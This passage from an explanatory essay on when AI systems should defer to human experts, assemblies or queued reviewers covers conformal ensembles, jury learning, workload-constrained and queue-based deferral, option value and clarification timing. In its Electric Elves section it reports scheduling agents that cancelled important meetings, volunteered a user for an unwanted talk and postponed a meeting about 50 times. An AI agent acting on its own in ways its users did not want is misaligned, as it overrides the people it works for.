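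In a simulation with ten experts, the conformal groups helped most when few experts were sure to be right. With only one or two such experts, a vote among the five highest-ranked was less than 80% accurate, because the others could outvote them, while the conformal groups were around 90% accurate. With three or more, the methods did equally well, because three is a majority of five.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) applies conformal inference to the answers instead of the experts. The system lists the answers that are still plausible given the model's output. If there is more than one, it picks the expert with the best record at telling those answers apart, regardless of that person's record on other cases. Researchers have since developed "top-k" deferral, in which the system may select several experts for the same case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lists this among recent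 extensions.

The method assumes that one expert is best for each case, and it consults others only when it can't identify that expert with certainty. The vote therefore has a different purpose from a jury's, although the two look a little alike.

### When disagreement is not a mistake

All these models assume one correct answer, so when two experts disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Dang and colleagues make this assumption because "expert reliability can only be assessed relative to a consistent source of truth". When Pitawela and colleagues have no correct answers to train on, they build a substitute by combining the annotators' labels, starting from a majority vote. Any annotator who departs from that consensus then counts as wrong.

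This is reasonable for horses and deer, but much less so for judging whether a comment is toxic, where people may disagree because they have different values or because some of them are the targets. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) treated such disagreement as information about who is answering. They asked what a particular group of people would say, rather than what the right label is.

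The study used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people on a scale from 0 to 4. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, the raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier learns a single combined label, which hides this disagreement.

Jury learning first builds a model that predicts how each rater would rate a comment, much as a film service predicts what each subscriber will like. The model uses the comment's text, the rater's demographic groups and the rater's identity. The person running the system, perhaps a moderator, then fills twelve jury seats by specifying characteristics, such as six women and six men, or a Black juror who is politically independent.

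The software draws raters at random to fit those seats. It doesn't ask them anything at this stage, but predicts how each would rate the new comment and averages the twelve predictions. It repeats this with 100 different draws and reports the median result as the verdict. It also reports how the juries divided, for instance that 85% of them would call the comment toxic.

The division of jury seats among groups can decide the outcome. Suppose the model predicts that one group would rate a comment 1.6 on average and another 0.6. A jury with six seats for each group averages 1.1, so the comment is judged toxic. With four seats for the first group and eight for the second, the average is 0.93 and the comment stays up. Gordon and colleagues included a tool that searches for the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict.

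The jury learning model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so individual information accounted for much of the improvement. The ordinary classifier's average error also varied by group, from 1.12 points for Black raters to 0.83 for Asian raters. Jury learning reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

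Gordon and colleagues tested whole verdicts by predicting the average rating for 550 sets of ten people who had rated the same comment. Jury learning was off by 0.27 points and the ordinary classifier by 0.41. Jury learning therefore did well at predicting an average of separate ratings, but this is no evidence about juries that deliberate, because the ten people never met and the researchers say they did not try to model deliberation.

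They also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse 16 of the designs. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times the representation they had in the original data. On average, their juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments the raters had disagreed about more than usual. The study could not measure whether those reversals were improvements, because the raters' opinions were the only standard available.

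### Choosing the best expert for a town

Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes repeatedly on closing streets to cars, and the same 600 residents are in favour each time. If the correct answer is whatever the vote decides, those 600 are always right and the other 400 always wrong. The best rule for deferring to several experts would pick one person from the majority and ask nobody else. A conformal ensemble would leave out all 400 opponents, which is correct by its own measure.

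This method is hard to fault as a way of predicting the vote, but using it to make the decision removes much of the losing side's reason to accept the result, which is that they had a vote too. Past votes also can't show that they would have lost anyway, because they might have persuaded others this time if the system had asked them.

Selecting experts still makes sense for the factual parts of such a question. If the town wants to know how much traffic a closure would push onto the next street, it should ask whoever has the best record of forecasting traffic. Using the same method to choose whose preferences count would be a mistake.

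A better fit is to treat the whole body as one expert, with a single output for "defer to the town". Everyone can still vote, and the rejector decides only whether to hold the vote. In the single-expert theory, the system defers when the expert's accuracy exceeds its own by at least the query cost c. If the town's verdict is the standard of correctness, the town is right with probability 1 by definition, so the system defers when its top probability is at most 1 − c. This is Chow's rule from 1970, with the probability referring to how the town would vote. The model doesn't need to compare experts, only to predict the verdict and estimate the query cost of a vote.

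Jury learning offers one way to make that prediction. If 97 of 100 simulated juries agree, convening a real one will probably change little, whereas a split of 55 to 45 is a reason to convene one. However, the split measures only how much the verdict depends on which jurors are drawn. If the model is wrong about most jurors in the same direction, all 100 simulated juries can agree on a verdict that no real jury would reach.

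The makeup of the jury also matters. In jury learning the operator chooses the groups and their proportions, and could leave out the people most affected, whereas a town's electoral roll includes everyone entitled to vote. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. They also warn that a platform could use a simulated jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

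## Models of deferral when reviewers are scarce

A fixed query cost is reasonable for a machine that occasionally sets aside a smudged letter. It fails when many cases compete for the same people, because a reviewer who takes one case makes the others wait. Facebook is an extreme example. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite 2023 company figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer a month. A query cost that suits an average day would leave reviewers idle on a quiet day and overload them on a busy one.

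### Quotas for a batch of cases

The simplest remedy is a quota. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) built a system called DeCCaF for teams such as a bank's fraud analysts. It divides cases into batches, perhaps one per working day. A capacity matrix lists how many cases each analyst can take in each batch, with a zero for anyone on leave. The bank fills in the matrix when it uses the system, so a new rota requires no retraining. A constant fee for each expert is less flexible because it stays the same when half the team is away.

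DeCCaF estimates how likely the classifier and each analyst are to be right on each case. A single model covers all the analysts by taking the analyst's identity as an input, and training it requires only one analyst's answer per case. A constraint solver then looks for the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions. Each case must go to either one analyst or the classifier, and nobody may exceed their quota.

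The solver considers the whole batch together because choosing the best expert for each case in turn can waste that expert's time. Suppose two analysts have room for one case each, with these chances of being right:

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 90% | 85% |
| Case 2 | 95% | 60% |

A system that assigns the cases in order gives case 1 to A, which leaves case 2 for B. The expected number of errors is then 0.5. Giving case 1 to B and case 2 to A lowers this to 0.2.

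Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones, with nine simulated analysts. A separate model first flagged suspicious applications, and the analysts and the classifier then shared these alerts roughly equally. In one scenario, a missed fraud had a cost of 1 and wrongly rejecting an honest applicant had a cost of 0.057. The total cost of errors per 100 alerts was 4.58 for the classifier alone, 4.0 for random assignment and 3.4 for DeCCaF. A version of Verma and colleagues' one-vs-all method, which passed a case to the next-best analyst when the best was at capacity, had a total cost of 3.63. DeCCaF was significantly better than this method in five of six scenarios, with an average cost reduction of 8.4%. In the sixth, it did no better than random assignment.

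The test can't show how much of the gain came from assigning cases together, because the one-vs-all method also used a separate model for each analyst. The equal shares fixed in advance how many alerts people would review, so the test is about who should get which case and provides little evidence on whether to defer.

Alves and colleagues also argue against joint training, because a classifier that has learned to leave some cases to people would do badly on those cases when the people were away. They warn that a skilled analyst may look worse in performance reviews because they receive all the hardest cases. They propose giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and comparing analysts only on those.

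### A price that rises with the queue

DeCCaF needs the whole batch before it can assign anything, and it cannot carry a backlog into the next day. The model in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* handles questions that arrive one at a time and wait when the experts are busy.

In each round, at most one question arrives. A language model answers it and attaches one of K confidence levels, for instance by producing 20 answers and counting how many agree. The system then either gives out the answer or adds the question to the experts' queue. Between rounds, the experts finish a random number of reviews. In the simplest version, they finish one with probability μ and otherwise none. If B questions are waiting at the start of a round, the cost of that round is

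c_hold · B + c_review · 1[deferred] + c_error · 1[kept and wrong].

The first term is the holding cost, a penalty for every question still waiting. At the end, the system also incurs the cost of clearing whatever remains in the queue.

A deferral therefore costs more than the review fee, because it lengthens the queue until the experts catch up. The marginal cost of deferral includes both:

M(B) = c_review + (expected future cost with the extra question in the queue − expected future cost without it).

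An engineer can compute these future costs by working backwards from the last round. If the system keeps the question, its expected cost is c_error times the chance that the answer is wrong, so it should defer when this cost exceeds M(B). This is Chow's rule with M(B)/c_error in place of the fixed cost c.

The paper proves that M(B) never falls as the queue grows, because each extra question adds at least as much to future costs as the one before it. The system therefore becomes more selective as work piles up, and may keep a question that it would have sent to reviewers when the queue was shorter.

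Suppose the holding cost is 1 per round, a review costs 5, an error costs 100 and μ is 0.1. For simplicity, assume no more questions arrive, so that only the cost of draining the queue counts. A question that joins an empty queue waits ten rounds on average. The round in which it joins has no holding cost, so the expected holding cost is 9, and adding the review gives a marginal cost of 14. Each question already in the queue adds another ten rounds to the expected wait.

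| Questions already waiting | Average wait in rounds | Marginal cost | Defer if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | 14% |
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 24% |
| 4 | 50 | 54 | 54% |
| 8 | 90 | 94 | 94% |
| 9 | 100 | 104 | never |

If more questions are on the way, the true thresholds are at least this high, because a question in the queue also makes later deferrals wait longer.

Faster reviewers lower the cost of deferral. In one of the paper's simulations, which used different costs, the share of questions answered correctly rose from 77% when experts had a 20% chance of finishing a review in each round to 99% when they finished one every round. Those figures count every deferred question as correct.

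### Learning when most answers go unchecked

So far, we have assumed that the language model's accuracy at each confidence level is known. In practice, the system has to estimate it from the experts' reviews. These labels are selective, because experts review only the questions that the system defers, and delayed, because a deferred question provides no information until an expert has reviewed it.

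An algorithm that relies on the accuracy observed so far may stop deferring at some confidence level if the first few reviewed answers there happen to be right. It then gets no more labels at that level, so it can't detect whether the level is unreliable. In 100 simulated runs on competition mathematics with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, this greedy approach's total loss exceeded the best policy's by between 11 and 10,658, with each error counted as a loss of 1. The excess tended to be largest in the runs that deferred least.

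The paper's own algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by being pessimistic about the language model. If experts have reviewed n answers at some level and a fraction ĥ of them were right, KL-PBD assumes the lowest accuracy q for which

n · kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T.

Here T is the total number of rounds, and kl(ĥ, q) measures how poorly a true accuracy of q would fit the observed fraction. With no reviews, the assumed accuracy is zero. With T = 100,000, the right-hand side is about 14, so 20 reviewed answers without a mistake give an assumed accuracy of only 50%, and 200 give 93%. KL-PBD also uses these assumed accuracies to compute the marginal cost, so it defers readily while labels are few but defers less when the queue is long.

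In the worked example, when the queue is empty, the system keeps a question only if the model is at least 86% accurate. For each confidence level, KL-PBD would need 93 correct answers in a row to assume that accuracy. A busy radiology department might review that many scans in a few days, but an assembly that settled ten questions a year would take more than nine years.

The paper measures regret against the best policy that knows the true accuracies and faces the same queue. If the accuracy at every level is at least γ away from the thresholds where the best decision changes, total regret grows no faster than K log T/γ. Without that condition, worst-case total regret grows roughly as √(KT), so a hundredfold increase in questions cuts worst-case regret per question about tenfold. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve much on these rates in general.

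The tests used recorded questions from school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exams, and the answer key served as the expert. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for a round of waiting, and the expert finished a review in 35% of rounds. On the medical questions, agreement among the model's answers was a poor guide to accuracy. When all 20 answers from Qwen3-4B agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. A system that treated the share of agreeing answers as a probability had a regret of 2,579 after 100,000 questions, compared with 100 for KL-PBD. On competition mathematics, where agreement was more informative, the simpler system did better, with a regret of 232 compared with 424 for KL-PBD. A less cautious variant of KL-PBD beat both, with a regret of 108.

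Ignoring the queue led to far higher regret. On the medical questions, when the expert had a 20% chance of finishing a review in each round, an algorithm that ignored the queue had a regret of 10,060 after 50,000 questions, compared with 66 for KL-PBD. When the expert cleared each question before the next arrived, the figures were 158 and 113. These tests are good evidence that the penalty for deferring should depend on the backlog, but they involved no real reviewers, whose speed and accuracy might change under pressure.

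### What the queue model implies for an assembly

If the experts are instead an assembly that finishes a case once in 1,000 rounds on average, and the other costs are unchanged, a question that joins an empty queue has an expected holding cost of 999. The marginal cost of deferral is then 1,004, while an error costs only 100. The system should therefore never defer, even when the queue is empty and its own answer is certain to be wrong.

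This conclusion assumes that every question has the same stakes. If an error on one question cost 10,000 instead of 100, deferring that question at a marginal cost of 1,004 would be worthwhile whenever the chance of error exceeded about 10%. The system would also have to consider whether to keep the assembly free in case a more important question came up.

The conclusion also depends on a fixed holding cost. If the holding cost were 0.01 per round instead of 1, the marginal cost would be about 15, and it would be worth asking the assembly when the chance of error was above 15%. Delay may do almost no harm for some questions, while others have a deadline after which an answer is useless, so a single constant cannot describe both.

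The model's third important assumption, that reviewers are always right, makes deferral look better than it is, because deferring to an assembly that could be wrong would save less than the full cost of an error. Even if the assembly's verdict defines the correct answer, the system should never defer at these costs.

### When the machine's decision stands in the meantime

Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation drops the assumptions of equal stakes and a fixed holding cost. The AI decides at once whether to keep or remove each post, and that decision stands until a reviewer changes it. A wrong decision does damage only during the post's lifetime, the period in which people would view it.

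Suppose that for some type of post, the better of the AI's two choices, keeping or removing the post, has an expected loss of r per period, and the post's lifetime is ℓ periods. The expected loss is rℓ without a review, and r times the smaller of d and ℓ with a review after d periods. Waiting for a review therefore never increases a post's expected loss, but admitting the post to the queue delays the reviews of others.

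r depends on how much posts of the same type differ, as well as on their average harm. Suppose half the posts of one type do 0.1 units of harm per period and the other half do 0.1 units of good. Their average harm is zero, but r is only 0.05. Suppose that in a second type, 80% of posts do 1 unit of harm and 20% do 2 units of good. These posts are harmful on average, so the AI removes them all, but r is 0.4 because the good posts are lost too. A platform that sends posts to reviewers when their average harm is close to zero would choose the first type, where a review achieves much less.

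Lykouris and Weng show why simple policies fail with an example in which one post arrives per period and reviewers finish a review in half the periods. Ideally, half the posts would get an immediate review, and the average loss would be half of rℓ. Leaving everything to the AI loses the full rℓ. Sending every post to reviewers eventually loses at least two-thirds of rℓ, because the backlog grows until posts' lifetimes end before a reviewer reaches them. A fixed threshold does no better in the worst case, since every post may fall on the same side of it.

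The BACID rule admits a post with lifetime ℓ if β · r · ℓ is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The weight β is 1 divided by the square root of the product of the number of types and the longest lifetime. With four types and a longest lifetime of 2,500 periods, β is 0.01. If r is 0.2, BACID admits a post with a lifetime of 2,500 periods only if at most five of its type are waiting, and a post with a lifetime of 500 only if at most one is. If the longest lifetime grows a hundredfold, the excess loss of the simple policies can also grow a hundredfold, but the bound on BACID's excess loss grows only about tenfold.

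This version of BACID assumes that the platform knows r for every type. If the platform has to learn r, the problem of selective labels returns. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but texts have a lifetime 96 times as long. An algorithm that uses the highest plausible value of r for each type still builds up a longer queue of texts, and reviewers always take posts from the longer queue. They almost certainly never review a video, so the AI never learns that most videos are harmful and leaves them all up. Lykouris and Weng solve this by adding a separate queue that reviewers serve first. It has room for one post, chosen because its label would help to classify later ones.

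For a slow assembly with nothing waiting, BACID and the queue model give opposite advice. BACID admits any post to an empty queue, because β · r · ℓ is never below zero. In Lykouris and Weng's model this does no harm, since the machine's decision would have stood anyway and a review has no query cost. Consulting an assembly does have a query cost, and a later verdict can't undo some decisions. But where a provisional decision can stand, their account of waiting is more realistic than a penalty for delay that grows without limit.

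Even if a case is admitted, the verdict may come too late to be useful. If the assembly has a 0.1% chance of finishing in each period, the chance of a verdict in time is about 10% for a decision that matters for 100 periods and over 99% for one that matters for 5,000. A slow body is therefore better suited to deciding a standing rule about what a platform allows than to ruling on a single post. One verdict on such a rule could also settle thousands of later cases, a benefit missing from both models, in which each review settles one case.

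## Models and field use of deferral when answers are slow

Faster reviewers shorten a queue like the one in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, but a citizens' assembly is slow even when it has no other cases waiting. A system that consults one needs estimates of how long the answer is likely to take and how much is lost with each further day of waiting. It also needs a plan in case no answer comes.

### Electric Elves

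In 2000, researchers at the University of Southern California encountered this problem with Electric Elves, a system they used in their own office. Each member of a research group had a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, volunteered the user to give talks and ordered lunch. The user usually had better information than Friday about whether they would get to a meeting on time, but might be away from their desk when Friday asked, leaving colleagues waiting in the meeting room.

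*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes an early version of Friday that learned from each user's past choices when to act and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for a reply, which wasted the time of colleagues who had gathered for a meeting. The researchers then had Friday decide by itself after five minutes without a reply.

This helped, but the agents still made serious mistakes once they ran 24 hours a day. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples. It also volunteered Tambe for a presentation Tambe was unwilling to give. Pynadath's agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose. One agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rule did not factor in the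 nuisance to everyone else.

### How long to wait for a reply

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed time limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a plan for who holds the decision and for how long. The simplest plan gives the user some minutes to reply and then returns the decision to the agent. Longer plans can pass control back and forth several times and include actions that allow more time, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes.

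To compare plans, the agent needs to know how good the user's decision and its own would be, how likely the user is to reply by each moment, what waiting costs, and what it costs to buy time. If the agent asks the user and takes the decision back at time T, the plan is worth

∫ P(t) · [Q_user − W(t)] dt, from 0 to T, + P(no reply by T) · [Q_agent − W(T)].

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q is the expected quality of a decision, and W(t) is the total cost of waiting until t. The first part covers replies that come in time, and the second covers the case where none does and the agent has to decide itself.

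Suppose the user's decision is worth 50 and the agent's is worth 30. The user has a 50% chance of replying in each ten-minute period. Waiting loses 4 in the first ten minutes, and the loss doubles with each further ten minutes as more people sit idle.

| Agent takes the decision back after | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes (never asks) | 30 |
| 10 minutes | 36 |
| 20 minutes | 37 |
| 30 minutes | 35.5 |
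| 40 minutes | 32.75 |

Each further ten minutes of waiting brings a 50% chance of a decision that is better by 20, an expected gain of 10. Delay loses 8 in the second ten minutes and 16 in the third, so the agent should stop waiting after 20 minutes. If it never took the decision back, the expected loss from delay would grow without limit, because each ten-minute period is half as likely to be needed as the one before but loses twice as much.

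If waiting cost a steady 4 per ten minutes, however, the agent should leave the decision with the user until the user answers. Scerri and colleagues proved more generally that when the chance of a reply stays the same and costs do not accelerate, an agent that was right to ask has no reason to take the decision back later, because its prospects never get worse.

Gaining extra time can help when waiting costs accelerate. If the user hasn't replied after 20 minutes, postponing the meeting might return the waiting cost to its starting level. The agent would then be back in a position worth 37, compared with 30 for deciding at that point, so postponing is worthwhile if it costs less than 7. Scerri and colleagues found that extra time is most valuable when the chance of a reply is moderate, because a prompt user doesn't need it and a user who is out of reach won't use it.

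In the office, users took about five minutes to reply at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when the question was whether to give a presentation. In the researchers' model, for a small meeting with the user in the office, an immediate decision by the agent had a value of 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely had a value of −277, and asking with a time limit had a value of 41.9. For a large meeting where the user would mostly listen and was away from the department, asking with a time limit had no higher value than deciding immediately.

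Ten people used the new version heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. About half of most users' meetings were rescheduled or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes by itself. None of the four earlier mistakes recurred, and the new ones were typically minor, such as asking a few minutes too soon. Few deferral models have a record of several months of real use. But the developers were among the users, and there was no comparison group. Some users also started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

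The agents sometimes had to decide when to stop waiting for a group to reply. To fill a presentation slot, one agent collected bids from up to nine people over several days, then either closed the bidding and chose a presenter or left the choice to the team leader. It chose the presenter itself in five of seven cases, once after only four bids. Nobody deliberated, so the process was very different from an assembly's, but it shows that a system can settle some group questions before everyone has replied.

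As the penalty for making colleagues wait increased, Friday would ask in more situations at first, and then in fewer. When the penalty was low, Friday's own mistakes also did little harm, so it had less reason to ask. When the penalty was very high, Friday couldn't risk a slow reply and acted alone, even though its decision was likely to be worse. An AI system facing an urgent and important question may be in the same position.

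### The value of keeping a choice open

Friday could usually correct a wrong decision about a meeting. Economists have studied decisions that can't be reversed. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered an owner who can preserve land now and still develop it later, but can't undo development. If the owner will learn more about the land's value in the meantime, keeping both choices open has a value of its own, called the option value.

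Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the formula as

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where E means the expected value, and B₀ and B₁ are the future benefits of preserving and developing the land. The first term is what the owner expects from learning the benefits and then choosing. The second is what the owner expects from having to choose on present knowledge. This is the value of information again, with the condition that the owner has not yet done anything irreversible.

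Suppose an AI system is considering an irreversible act that gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 otherwise. Doing nothing is worth 0. A panel can say for certain whether the act is good, but waiting for its answer loses 15.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 | 20 |
| Wait for the verdict | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 15 | 45 |
| Act now, undo a mistake for 10 | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 | 56 |

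The verdict raises the expected result from 20 to 60 by preventing the harmful acts, so its option value is 40. Waiting is better than acting now as long as the delay lowers the expected result by less than 40. If the delay lowers it by 15, waiting for an imperfect panel is still better as long as the panel is right more than 75% of the time.

In the last row, the system can undo the act. Its best plan is then to act at once, ask the panel anyway, and reverse the act if the panel objects. This plan remains best until the cost of undoing a mistake, including any harm done before the verdict arrives, exceeds 37.5. Whether to wait for a slow body may therefore depend more on how easily somebody can reverse the decision than on how uncertain the system is.

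*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applies similar reasoning to firms. A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, which it uses up by building. The usual rule, to invest whenever expected benefits exceed costs, leaves out the value of that lost option. In simulations for *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986), the best policy under reasonable assumptions was to wait until the benefits were twice the costs.

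*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that Arrow and Fisher's option value differs from Dixit and Pindyck's, although Fisher had argued that the two were equivalent. Arrow and Fisher's is the value of learning for someone who waits, which is 40 in the example. Dixit and Pindyck's is how much better off the decision maker is for being able to wait, after subtracting the cost of delay. In the example it is 45 − 20 = 25. Anyone who uses Arrow and Fisher's number still has to compare it with the cost of delay, which is already subtracted in Dixit and Pindyck's and would otherwise be counted twice.

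Arrow and Fisher's model assumes that information arrives with time, whatever the decision maker does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning. But some information arrives only if somebody acts. A town may learn more about closing a street from a month's trial than from a year of debate, in which case waiting keeps the choice open but teaches the town little. *Quasi-option value*, in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, points out that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. The same guide describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than how the researchers valued the forest.

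### When a long-running agent should ask

An agent that keeps working without an answer makes some of its choices irreversible. Suppose a company asks an AI agent for a quarterly report, and the agent spends 30 steps on a table before learning that the company meant fiscal quarters rather than calendar quarters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, use this example to explain why a clarification loses value over time. In their model, an answer is worth at most its initial value multiplied by the share of the work that doesn't yet depend on a guess.

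To measure the loss, they removed one piece of information from the instructions for each of 84 tasks, then supplied it after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the task normally needs. The agents could not ask for the information themselves, so the experiment measures the effect of timing separately from their skill at noticing that something is missing. They tested four language models in more than 6,000 runs.

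The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The missing information was either the goal (what the user wanted produced) or an input (such as which data to use). The tool-use tasks come from the MCP-Atlas benchmark, and the code repairs from SWE-Bench Pro.

| Information arrived | Goal, tool use | Goal, code repair | Input, tool use | Input, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
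| At the start | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.63 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal was extremely valuable 10% of the way through and worthless by 70%. Missing inputs lost their value more gradually, perhaps because an agent can find some of them by exploring. Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none, but their code-repair results contradict this, since learning the goal at 70% still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.81. Late clarification may have helped there because an agent can rewrite code, while the tool-use tasks were short and usually had only one correct approach. Each figure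 is based on only about 20 to 30 combinations of task and model, so small differences between rows mean little.

On the tool-use tasks, agents did equally badly with and without the missing constraints, such as a rule or a spending limit, so those tasks don't show whether it matters when a constraint arrives. In code repair, the success rate was 0.81 when the constraint arrived 10% of the way through the run, 0.68 when it arrived at 90%, and 0.56 when it never arrived. On a third benchmark, of simulated office work, timing made little difference because the agents mostly failed even with full instructions.

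Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of the office tasks in which three models from late 2025 could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The tool-use results suggest that these questions came far too late for clarifying the goal to help. But on the office tasks, learning the goal made no reliable difference at any point, so these sessions can't show how much asking late hurt performance.

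In these experiments, the answer arrived the moment the agent needed it. With a slow body, the agent has to ask earlier, by the length of the delay. If a task takes an hour and the answer takes a month, even a question at the first step is too late for an agent that keeps working. It would have to stop or do only work that doesn't depend on the answer, and there is very little such work when the question is about the goal.

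### Looking more than one step ahead

In the meeting example, Friday could find the right time limit by repeatedly checking whether one more period of waiting is worthwhile. This works because the cost of waiting keeps rising, so if the next ten minutes aren't worth it, no later ones will be. In general, choosing when to stop gathering information and act is an optimal stopping problem, and a decision based only on the next step can be wrong.

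Suppose a system is 80% sure of one of two answers and can consult advisers one at a time, each of whom is independently right 70% of the time. If the first adviser disagrees, the system is still 63% sure and keeps its answer. The first opinion can't change the decision, so a system that looks only one step ahead gives it no value and never asks. But if a second adviser also disagrees, the system's confidence falls to 42% and it should switch. Suppose the system plans to consult a second adviser whenever the first disagrees, and an error means a loss of 100. This plan reduces the average loss by 2.6 and uses an average of 1.38 opinions, so it is worthwhile if the query cost is less than about 1.9 per opinion.

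A short-sighted rule can also hand over too soon. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, modelled a small language model that can pass a problem to a stronger one at any point while writing its answer. As it writes, signals such as its uncertainty about the next word update the estimated probability that its answer will be right. The short-sighted rule compares handing over now with finishing alone, as though there would be no later chance to hand over. It transfers the problem if the estimated probability is below

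q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L,

where q is the stronger model's accuracy, γ is the cost of handing over, L is the cost of an error, κ is the cost of each step, and T − t is the number of steps left.

In Shaikh's simulation, q was 0.9, γ was 0.15, L was 1 and κ was 0.002, with 40 steps. The threshold after the first step is therefore about 0.83. Since the small model was right only 60% of the time, this rule ended the small model's attempt at the first step on 62% of problems. But another step carried a penalty of only 0.002 and might have shown that the small model was doing well.

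Shaikh found the best rule by working backwards from the last step, comparing the cost of handing over with the expected cost of continuing and choosing again later. The resulting thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the answer, then jumped to 0.75 at the end, when no more evidence could arrive. This rule handed over 40% of problems, compared with 68% for the short-sighted rule. It was also more accurate (96.0% compared with 93.4%) and had a lower average cost for computing and handovers (0.111 compared with 0.129).

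Shaikh chose the simulation's assumptions to match the theory. A separate test with real coding models used a constant threshold, so that test provides no evidence for a changing one. The stronger model also answers immediately. If the helper takes months to answer, gathering evidence before asking delays the answer further. It may be better to ask at once, keep gathering evidence while waiting, and withdraw the question if it proves unnecessary. That suits a helper who loses little when a question is withdrawn, but an assembly may already have hired staff and invited its members.

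### When the answer takes months

The question itself may change over several months. A panel might spend a year deciding whether to allow a technology that another has replaced by the time the verdict arrives. In the example of the irreversible act, suppose a change in the question makes the verdict useless, and the system falls back on its own judgement, which is still worth 20. If waiting loses 15, it beats acting now only if the verdict has at least a 37.5% chance of still applying.

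If a deadline passes before the verdict arrives, the system can no longer act and loses even the 20 it could have had by acting alone. Waiting is then better than acting alone only if the verdict has more than about a 58% chance of arriving in time. The system can lower this threshold back to 37.5% by planning, as Friday did, to take the decision back just before the deadline.

Taking a decision back from an assembly is a bigger step than taking back a lunch order, because the members may reasonably feel the decision was theirs. An assembly could address this by specifying in advance what the system may do if the members haven't finished by a given date. Friday's users could set a similar rule by forbidding it to act alone in certain situations, such as the last five minutes before a meeting.

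An assembly's response time also follows a different pattern from an office worker's. Friday's model assumed that users were equally likely to reply in any minute, so having already waited was no reason to wait longer. An assembly with a fixed reporting date has almost no chance of replying early, but the remaining wait shrinks every day. If waiting was worthwhile at the start, it usually becomes more worthwhile as the date approaches, unless each day of delay starts to do much more harm or the date slips.

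Finally, waiting can favour one side. While a town debates whether to close a street to cars, the street stays open, as opponents of the closure want. Similarly, the OECD guide notes that postponing climate action avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. A single delay cost, like the 15 in the example, adds up everyone's losses without recording who bears them.

The side that benefits from delay also has a reason to prolong it. If the system leaves the street open while it waits for a decision, opponents of the closure gain from every postponed meeting, and if it closes the street, supporters gain. A temporary closure for part of the waiting period would divide the burden of delay between the two sides and give the town some evidence about traffic before it votes.

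## Tests that use recorded or simulated human answers

Most tests of deferral involve no live person. Researchers collect human answers in advance, or write a program that produces them, and then compute what a deferring system would have scored. By contrast, Electric Elves had real users, who were sometimes away from their desks.

Each record contains a case, its correct answer and a person's past answer, as in the training data for learning to defer. When the system defers, the researchers score the person's recorded answer.

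Suppose a machine is wrong on 100 of 1,000 recorded scans and a doctor on 80. A rejector defers 300 scans to the doctor, and on these the machine is wrong 70 times and the doctor 20. The system then makes 50 errors, 30 on the scans it keeps and 20 on those it defers. If each query counts as a tenth of an error, the total loss is 80, compared with 100 for the machine alone and 180 for the doctor alone. Researchers can recalculate the loss for another query cost, or for hundreds of other rules, without taking up more of the doctor's time.

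### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Two decades after building the LookOut email assistant, Horvitz returned to the subject with recorded human answers. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) jointly trained the part of a system that answers and the part that decides when to ask a person.

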